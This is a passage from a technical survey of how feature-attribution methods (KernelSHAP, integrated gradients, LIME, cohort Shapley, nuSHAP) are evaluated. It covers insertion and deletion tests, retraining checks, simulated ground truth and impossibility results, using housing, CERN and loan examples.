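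The first data set describes houses for sale in Bangalore by 38 variables, nearly all of them yes-or-no. A neural network predicted prices in units of 10 million rupees. The researchers trained it on part of the 1,591 complete records and tested the explanations on 391 others. They describe these as 20% of the records, but 20% of 1,591 is 318. The second data set is the CERN data set used to test cohort Shapley, with 16 variables and 2,000 held-out collisions.

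To choose a reference for each target, the researchers took the 20 most similar observations that differed from the target on enough variables (at least 12 for the houses, all 16 for the collisions) and picked the one whose prediction differed most from the target's. Mixing values from similar observations should produce fewer unrealistic combinations, and a large difference in prediction leaves something to explain.

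| Method | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.535 | 16.752 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.118 | 16.646 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.319 | 15.845 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.620 | 7.940 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.310 | 0.226 |
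| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.380 | −0.268 |

KernelSHAP's insertion score for the houses is about 165,000 rupees per variable. It led integrated gradients by 0.057 on insertion, with a standard error of 0.007, but the two tied on deletion, where its lead was only 0.001. The test puts the two gradient methods at a disadvantage because, unlike the four leading methods, they do not use the reference in their calculations.

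KernelSHAP needed much more computation to achieve its small lead. For each house, it used 120,000 samples, 240 times the 500 points along a line that integrated gradients used. For the collisions, the researchers computed KernelSHAP exactly, which took 65,536 model evaluations per collision, one for each subset of the variables. The computation for integrated gradients grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but the researchers had to treat yes-or-no variables as continuous to use it.

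### The choice of reference

Hama and colleagues repeated the CERN comparison with two other kinds of reference, a collision picked at random and an artificial collision with the average value of every variable. The first five rows of the table show mean scores, and the last row shows the correlation, across targets, between KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores.

| | Similar collision, different prediction | Random collision | Average collision |
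|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, insertion | 18.5 | 30.4 | 23.5 |
| LIME, insertion | 17.3 | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Input × gradient, insertion | 7.6 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Random order, insertion | −0.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Random order, deletion | −0.3 | −3.8 | −4.3 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | −0.28 | 0.59 |

KernelSHAP came first every time, but other results changed a great deal. LIME got 93% of KernelSHAP's insertion score with the first kind of reference and 51% with the third. Input × gradient rose from fifth place to second, probably because the researchers had standardised the variables, so that the average collision was zero on all of them. Multiplying a slope by the variable's value is then the same as multiplying it by the distance from the reference, even though input × gradient ignores the reference.

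The last row is more troubling because it shows that, with random pairs, KernelSHAP tended to do worse at deletion on the collisions where it did well at insertion. Hama and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to the predictions, which have a lower limit but a long upper tail, so a curve can go further above the line than below it.

The choice of replacement can matter even more for images. Hama and colleagues scored one explanation of why a classifier classified a photograph as an albatross, changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. The deletion AUC, for which lower is better, was 0.27 with black pixels, 0.37 with white, 0.66 with the mean colour and 0.98 with a blurred copy of the image.

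In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods for ResNet50, using over 2,000 images and a range of replacements for the deleted pixels, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

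They also prove that the best method depends on how the variables are replaced, even for linear models. Suppose the model is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the target is (1, 5). Setting *x*₁ to zero changes the prediction by 3 and setting *x*₂ to zero changes it by 5, so *x*₂ matters more. But the same amount of noise changes the prediction three times as much when added to *x*₁ as when added to *x*₂, so *x*₁ then matters more. Input × gradient and integrated gradients are among the best methods for replacement by zero, while methods based on the slope alone are best for added noise. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two replacements measure different things, as the different references did in the measles example.

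### Inputs outside the data, again

Like many of the methods they score, the tests use unrealistic inputs. Gomez and colleagues objected in 2022 that half-deleted images look nothing like the images in the training data. In the CERN data, the intermediate inputs also violate the laws of physics. Eight of the 16 variables are determined by the other eight. For example, the square of an electron's transverse momentum is the sum of the squares of two other momenta in the table. A hybrid with one of these three numbers from another collision almost never satisfies that equation.

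One random pair of collisions had an insertion score above 150. Hama and colleagues call this anomalous because the recorded masses lie between 2 and 110. That comparison is misleading because the score adds up 15 intermediate predictions, so an average excess of 10 would bring it to 150. However, their plot of the curve does show a very unusual response to artificial inputs. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both scored highly because they found the variables that caused this response.

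Researchers disagree about which of the two tests this harms more. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also reports that deletion scores are better for explanations that pick out small, sharp regions, and insertion scores are better for more diffuse ones. Picard and colleagues confirm the first point with measurements showing that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not far outside it. Yet they found insertion rankings much more stable across replacements. They think this is because a method does well at insertion by restoring the image to something familiar in as few steps as possible. If so, the stability is not evidence that the test measures faithfulness.

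None of the replacements tested both removed the information in the pixels and kept the images realistic. The classifier often remained confident even when the replacement filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose building a replacement for each model. This improves the trade-off, but a score would then depend on one more artificial construction.

### Rankings, and scores as targets

Gomez and colleagues also pointed out that the tests use only the order of the attributions. Attributions of 3, 1 and −1 get the same score as attributions of 300, 0.2 and 0.1. If a loan applicant is told that income accounts for nine tenths of the gap between her score and the average, a high ABC supports at most the claim that income ranks first, not the figure of nine tenths.

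The tests can be badly misleading even as a check on rankings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately incorrect explanation called Fake-CAM that can outscore leading methods on existing faithfulness measures. The survey also finds that insertion, deletion and two tests that remove pixels in other ways often rank the same methods differently. It attributes the problem to altered images that no longer follow the distribution of the training data.

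Another difficulty is that researchers have begun to optimise the scores directly. Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned neural networks to improve the insertion and deletion scores of LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods while keeping the networks accurate. This may well make a model easier to explain, but a high score can then come from the model as much as from the explanation, so scores from different models are a poor basis for comparing explanation methods.

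Møller and colleagues instead train a second network to produce attributions with a large insertion area, and report higher faithfulness than competing methods. A method trained on a score should do well on that score, so their results on other measures, such as stability, are better evidence. They state their premise in the title and describe how to verify attributions as an open question. Their definition of deletion also differs from the original because it removes the least important pixels first. This makes the deletion curve a mirror image of the insertion curve when both use the same replacement. Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing deletion scores from different papers.

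### Judging cohort Shapley by these tests

Cohort Shapley does not fit the usual deletion and insertion tests because they run the model on hybrid inputs. In their paper on model-free importance, Hama and colleagues define a second version that uses cohort means. The curve starts at the average prediction for everyone. The test then adds the target's values in order of their attributions and plots the mean prediction of the remaining cohort after each addition.

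In the example of five people with colours and breakfasts, cohort Shapley gives colour a value of 35 and breakfast a value of 5. Revealing colour first raises the mean from 40 to 70, and revealing breakfast then raises it to 80, for an insertion score of 10. Revealing breakfast first leaves the mean at 40, and revealing colour then raises it to 80, for a score of −20.

Like cohort Shapley, this version uses only recorded predictions. But the points on the curve are the same cohort means that cohort Shapley uses to compute its attributions, so a good score shows only that the method summarised those means well, not whether they were worth summarising. In the earlier example, the loan applicant resembles nobody else on any of four variables and gets −10 for each. The mean drops by 40 with the first variable and then stays there, so every order, including a random one, gets −60 for insertion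 and +60 for deletion. Someone who did not compare the deletion score of 60 with random orders could mistake it for success.

The counterexample about Shapley orders also applies to cohort Shapley, since it depends only on the values of the subsets. Even if the model is additive, dependence between variables is enough to cause overlaps in cohort means, so cohort Shapley's order need not be the best on its own test.

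In the earlier CERN tables, cohort Shapley did best on cohort means but far worse than KernelSHAP on hybrids. Hama and colleagues had expected each kind of method to do better on its own kind of test, though they have not proved that it must. Part of the gap on hybrids arises because KernelSHAP was given the reference collision that the test would use, while cohort Shapley compares the target with all the collisions in the data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because input × gradient did not use the reference either and still scored higher than cohort Shapley.

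A likelier reason is the dependence among the 16 variables, because of which cohort Shapley can attribute importance to a variable that the model ignores. Switching such a variable does not improve the score in the hybrid test, so the test's scores are nearly irrelevant to an auditor who is looking for redlining and needs those attributions.

The tests are more reliable when both methods estimate the same quantity, as cohort Shapley and its fast approximation, IGCS, do. A lower score for IGCS then means that it ordered the variables worse, except in cases where the exact Shapley order is not the best one.

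## Tests against known answers and practical tasks

In a deletion test, a prediction may move only because the altered input is unlike the training data. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to exclude this, called ROAR (remove and retrain), in which a new model learns from the altered data before anyone measures its accuracy. (She is not the Hooker who criticised permutation importance with Mentch.)

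### Removing variables and retraining

ROAR has five steps:

1. Explain the prediction for every observation, and rank that observation's variables.
2. In every row, overwrite the top-ranked variables with an uninformative value, such as the average.
3. Train a new model on the altered rows.
4. Measure its error on held-out data.
5. Repeat with a larger share of the variables.

If the ranking is good, the error should rise steeply at first and then level off, because the most useful variables went first.

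Hama and colleagues applied ROAR to KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on the Bangalore housing and CERN collision data. They overwrote 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the variables, and retrained the model five times at each level. The error curves were almost straight, so overwriting the top-ranked variables did about as much damage as overwriting the bottom-ranked ones. As a control, they ranked the variables by signed attribution, which puts a variable with a large negative attribution last even though it matters a lot. This ranking should have done clearly worse than ranking by absolute value, but it did nearly as well.

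They found these results surprising and offered two explanations. Perhaps neither method can identify the variables that matter for accuracy, or perhaps most variables can be replaced by a combination of others. The second explanation fits the CERN data, where eight of the 16 variables can be derived from the other eight and a retrained model can recover much of the lost accuracy.

ROAR measures importance to accuracy, while Shapley attributions concern importance to a prediction. It also cannot distinguish marginal from cohort Shapley in the lender's data, where the applicants who live in the district are exactly those who belong to the minority. Marginal Shapley ranks the district first, and cohort Shapley ranks the two variables equally. Whichever variable we overwrite first, the retrained model uses the other and loses no accuracy. Once both are overwritten, it can use neither, so the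 two methods get identical accuracy curves.

The overwritten values can leak information too. Suppose income ranks first for most applicants with very low incomes, and debts rank first for most others. Step 2 then replaces most low earners' incomes with the average, and the new model can learn that anyone with exactly the average income is probably a low earner. Its accuracy stays high, which makes the ranking look worse than it is.

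Hama and colleagues did not include cohort Shapley in this experiment, because retraining is expensive and they limited it to two methods.

### Scrambling the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018 for saliency maps, which mark the pixels of an image by importance. According to Hama and colleagues, it has two versions. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. Either way, the network no longer recognises anything, so explanations of its output should change a great deal, but some methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image without using the classifier. In a 2020 follow-up, Adebayo's team trained a model on images whose backgrounds they had correlated with the labels, and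 checked whether the explanations showed that the model was using the backgrounds.

A method that fails the scrambling check has a serious problem, but passing is little evidence that it works. A program that assigned importance at random would pass easily, because its answers would change on every run.

The 2018 check is a year older than cohort Shapley, but its outcome is easy to work out for a method that uses only recorded inputs and predictions. Randomizing the model's weights changes its predictions, which changes the cohort means and therefore the attributions. Uniqueness Shapley values would not change, because they don't depend on the predictions.

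Cohort Shapley has one weak case. The loan applicant who resembles nobody on any of four variables gets an attribution of −10 for each. If random weights put her score 24 points above the average, she gets 6 for each. The four variables would be tied under any model. An analyst could check for this by shuffling the other applicants' predictions and recomputing the attributions several times. If the attributions' relative sizes hardly change, the cohorts are too small for the explanation to depend on what the model does with each variable.

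### Simulated data

In a simulation, researchers write the formula that generates the outcomes, so they know which variables it uses and can compare importance scores with it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues generated two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that was a multiple of the first. They fitted boosted trees to 10,000 observations, repeated this 100 times, and measured importance with SAGE, a global Shapley value based on how much each variable improves predictive performance. SAGE assigned some importance to the second variable, although the formula does not use it, and they warn that such results can lead to false discoveries.

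This is not an estimation error, because the earlier formula for Shapley effects, ρ²/2, makes the second variable's correct share 18%. Other ways of measuring importance give other answers for the same data, even if the model has learned the formula perfectly:

| Measure | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect when we change the input and rerun the model | 100% | 0% |
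| Explained variance lost if we drop the variable and refit | 64% | 0% |
| Variance the variable explains by itself | 100% | 36% |
| Shapley share of the explained variance | 82% | 18% |

The top row matches importance to the prediction and, in this example, causal importance, while the second row matches importance to accuracy. A benchmark that uses either row as ground truth will penalize conditional Shapley and cohort Shapley. A benchmark based on which variables carry information about the outcome will instead penalize the methods that give the second variable zero. Neither benchmark can establish which method is better until importance is defined.

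Researchers have tried to settle this question with axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed in 2024 that a variable's importance in a linear model should equal its squared coefficient, regardless of its correlation with the other variables. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a different standard. Under it, district and minority membership would both score zero in the lender's data because neither adds information beyond the other, even though either one determines every prediction. They exclude such cases by assuming that no variable is an exact function of the rest, but the CERN data also violate this assumption.

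The formula can be ambiguous even without correlation. In one cited example, the outcome is normal with mean *x*₁ and variance *x*₂, which are independent variables. The best prediction of the average outcome does not depend on *x*₂. But *x*₂ determines how far the outcome is likely to stray from that average, so it is hard to call it irrelevant.

Real data occasionally come with part of an answer key. In the CERN collisions, the combined mass *M* of two particles follows almost entirely from their energies and momenta:

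*M*² ≈ (*E*₁ + *E*₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²

Hama and colleagues report an average error below 0.6%. They point out that, because the particles' charges do not appear, an analyst could check whether a model wrongly relies on them. They made such checks but left the results out of their article. The physics does not determine how to divide the credit between a particle's energy and its momenta, because the energy can be calculated from the momenta.

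Exact Shapley values can be used to check software that estimates them. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) tested SHAP on models built from six public data sets with six to ten yes-or-no variables each. They converted the models into circuits that allow exact calculation, then compared SHAP's ranking of the variables with the exact ranking for 3,200 inputs. The rankings agreed completely for only 113 inputs, or 3.5%. For 70% of the inputs, at most eight pairs of variables were in the wrong order, out of 45 possible pairs when there are ten variables. The test measures the accuracy of the estimates and does not address which value function to use. Cohort Shapley values can be computed exactly when there are few variables.

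### A relevant variable that scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva mainly object to the exact values. They first ask, as a matter of logic, which of the target's values are enough to guarantee the prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of variables that, when fixed at the target's values, guarantees the same prediction whatever the other variables are, and no smaller part of the set does so. A variable is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

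*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary variables. The model predicts 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. When *x*₁ = 0, it predicts −1/2 if *x*₂ = 0 and 3/2 if *x*₂ = 1. The prediction for the target, (1, 1), is 1. Fixing *x*₁ = 1 guarantees that prediction and fixing *x*₂ = 1 does not, so *x*₁ is relevant and *x*₂ is irrelevant.

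Their value function is the average prediction over all inputs that agree with the target on the known variables, with every input equally likely:

| Variables known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| *x*₁ | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning *x*₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning *x*₂, the irrelevant variable, adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it receives the entire total of 1/4.

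The two variables are independent here, so marginal and conditional Shapley use the same four averages. Cohort Shapley uses them too if the four inputs appear equally often in the data and only equal values count as similar. Using only real observations does not prevent this problem.

The zero arises because having *x*₁ = 1 raises the target's prediction relative to some reference points and lowers it relative to others, and these effects cancel in the average. Compared with (0, 0), whose prediction is −1/2, *x*₁ gets 1/2 and *x*₂ gets 1. Compared with (0, 1), whose prediction is 3/2, *x*₁ gets −1/2 and *x*₂ gets 0. The remaining reference points, (1, 0) and the target itself, contribute nothing. Squared cohort Shapley does not remove the problem, since it gives −1/16 to *x*₁ and 1/8 to *x*₂.

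*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant variables above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues answer the objection that such functions are artificial by presenting models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output never jumps. These results do not show how often trained models behave this way, although Huang and Marques-Silva searched systematically through functions of three and four variables and judged the problems "not at all uncommon".

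How much this matters depends on whether relevance is the right standard. Shapley's dummy axiom allows a variable to have a value of zero without being a dummy. *x*₁ is an example, since it changes the average in both orders. The 1/4 for *x*₂ also has a basis, because someone who knows only that *x*₂ = 1 should raise their guess from 3/4 to 5/4. The counterexamples are therefore compatible with the axioms, but they refute a common reading of the results, that a zero means the variable played no part.

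### A value function based on guarantees

Huang and Marques-Silva doubted in 2023 that a new value function could repair the problem with a reasonable amount of computation. For one class of models, deciding whether a variable is relevant is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. By January 2025, *The Explanation Game* attributed the flaws solely to the value function and adopted one in which *v*(*u*) is 1 if fixing the variables in *u* guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, *x*₁ then gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0.

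The program nuSHAP estimates these values by sampling random orders of the variables. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only within a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This makes it similar to cohort Shapley with an equality rule, since both methods collect the observations that match the target on *u*. Cohort Shapley then averages their predictions, while nuSHAP checks whether they all have the same prediction as the target.

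The sample version therefore shares some of cohort Shapley's difficulties. Among the lender's recorded applicants, either district or minority membership is enough to guarantee the prediction, so the variable that the model never uses gets half the credit. An applicant who matches nobody forms a cohort of one, in which the predictions trivially agree, so each of her four variables gets 1/4.

The repair also discards the size of an effect. A variable that could move a loan score by one point can get as much credit as one that could move it by fifty, unless the analyst sets a tolerance below which changes do not count. This may not matter for a yes-or-no decision, but it is a serious problem when the model predicts a price.

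Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits, with 50 test cases for each table and 20 for the digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. The mean overlap was 0 for the digits, 0.05 to 0.53 for eight of the tables, and 0.70 and 0.84 for the other two. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the programs. That is too strong for the iris flower data, which scored 0.84, because a random order of its four variables would average only about 0.4.

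Where the rankings differ, the comparison can't show which is better, because the two programs measure different things. The comparison did not include cohort Shapley.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues avoid the dispute over importance by choosing tasks with definite answers. In the recourse task, a user wants to know whether raising or lowering a variable would do more to increase the prediction. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the prediction responds at all to small changes in variables such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

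Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Under a linear method, if the model is a sum of one function per variable, each variable gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also needs assumptions about the data and the models:

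- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the target's.
- The reference data include some values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

A user might apply a rule to the variable's attribution to decide between any two ways the model could behave near the target, such as rising and falling. Under the theorem, any such rule's success rates on the worst-case rising model and the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves.

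Suppose a score depends only on income. Half the reference applicants earn $50,000 and half earn $100,000, and the target applicant earns $50,000. Two models both give her a score of 50, but near her income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Both models give a score of 30 at $100,000, so the average score is 40 and income gets an attribution of 10 in each. An applicant who takes the positive attribution to mean that slightly more income would help is right about only one of the models. We could also give either model any other attribution by changing its score at $100,000, without altering how it behaves near her income.

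This result concerns the worst case, and it may not apply when more is known about the model. If the bank guarantees that its score never falls as income rises, the applicant has her answer without any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined an average case. One version uses the models *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and the target at *x* = 1. If the reference values average zero and their mean square is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

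### Does the theorem cover cohort Shapley?

Cohort Shapley is complete if similarity means equality and the analysis includes every input to the model. It is not linear when variables depend on each other. In the earlier three-variable example, the model *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ is a sum of single-variable functions in which the function for *x*₃ is zero. A complete and linear method must assign *x*₃ zero, but cohort Shapley assigned it 8/252 when one combination was missing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for the marginal version of SHAP. They expect something similar to hold for the conditional version, but say it would require a different proof, which they leave for future work.

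For cohort Shapley, a shorter argument works without linearity. Any two models that agree on every recorded applicant get identical attributions, as the lender's four models do. If no other recorded applicant falls within the range of changes the target is considering, one model's prediction can rise over that range while the other's falls, and no rule based on the attributions can distinguish the two models. In the income example, cohort Shapley also gives 10 for both models.

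This rules out cohort Shapley as a general tool for advising people what to change, but not as a way to describe recorded decisions.

### The experiments on recourse and spurious features

Worst cases may be rare among models that people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets, including one of credit applications, and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network. They then varied one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and used the model's recorded outputs to determine the correct answers. For recourse, the correct answer was the direction with the higher average output. For spurious features, the model counted as responding to a variable if the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases.

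SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Three methods that use only the model's behavior near the target, the gradient, SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient) and LIME, did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The answer key favors methods that describe small changes, so the advantage of local methods is unsurprising, but SHAP's failure on the same task is still a reason for caution when using it for recourse. The experiments did not include cohort Shapley or any other conditional version. The SHAP values were also estimates, based on 100 reference observations and 500 subsets, and estimation error may have contributed to the poor results.

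Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature* of eligibility rules for cancer trials. Its researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. But a value can also be zero because opposite effects cancel, as in the two-variable example above, so a trial that dropped such a rule could get a different result.

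When an analyst can run the model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing it directly. Suppose that the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and we want to detect whether a change of up to 0.05 in one variable can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, each random trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five trials find it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. For ten variables changing together, they estimate that detecting such an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. An outside auditor of COMPAS cannot use this method because it requires running the model.

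### Rules in place of people

The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues simulate a user by applying a threshold to an attribution. Huang and Marques-Silva warn that Shapley values will mislead human decision-makers, but their evidence comes from calculations, not from tests with people. Both kinds of evidence show what information an attribution contains, not how people use it. A loan officer might ignore a misleading attribution, correct it using information the model doesn't include, or trust a wrong score more because an explanation came with it.

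Measuring such effects requires an experiment in which some people see the prediction with its explanation and others see only the prediction. The experiment would have to assess separately how well people predict what the model will do, spot its errors, and make decisions, because an explanation could help them predict the model's behavior but make their decisions worse. For cohort Shapley, it would be useful to test whether readers who see credit for minority membership conclude that the model uses it as an input, the misreading that Sundararajan and Najmi feared.
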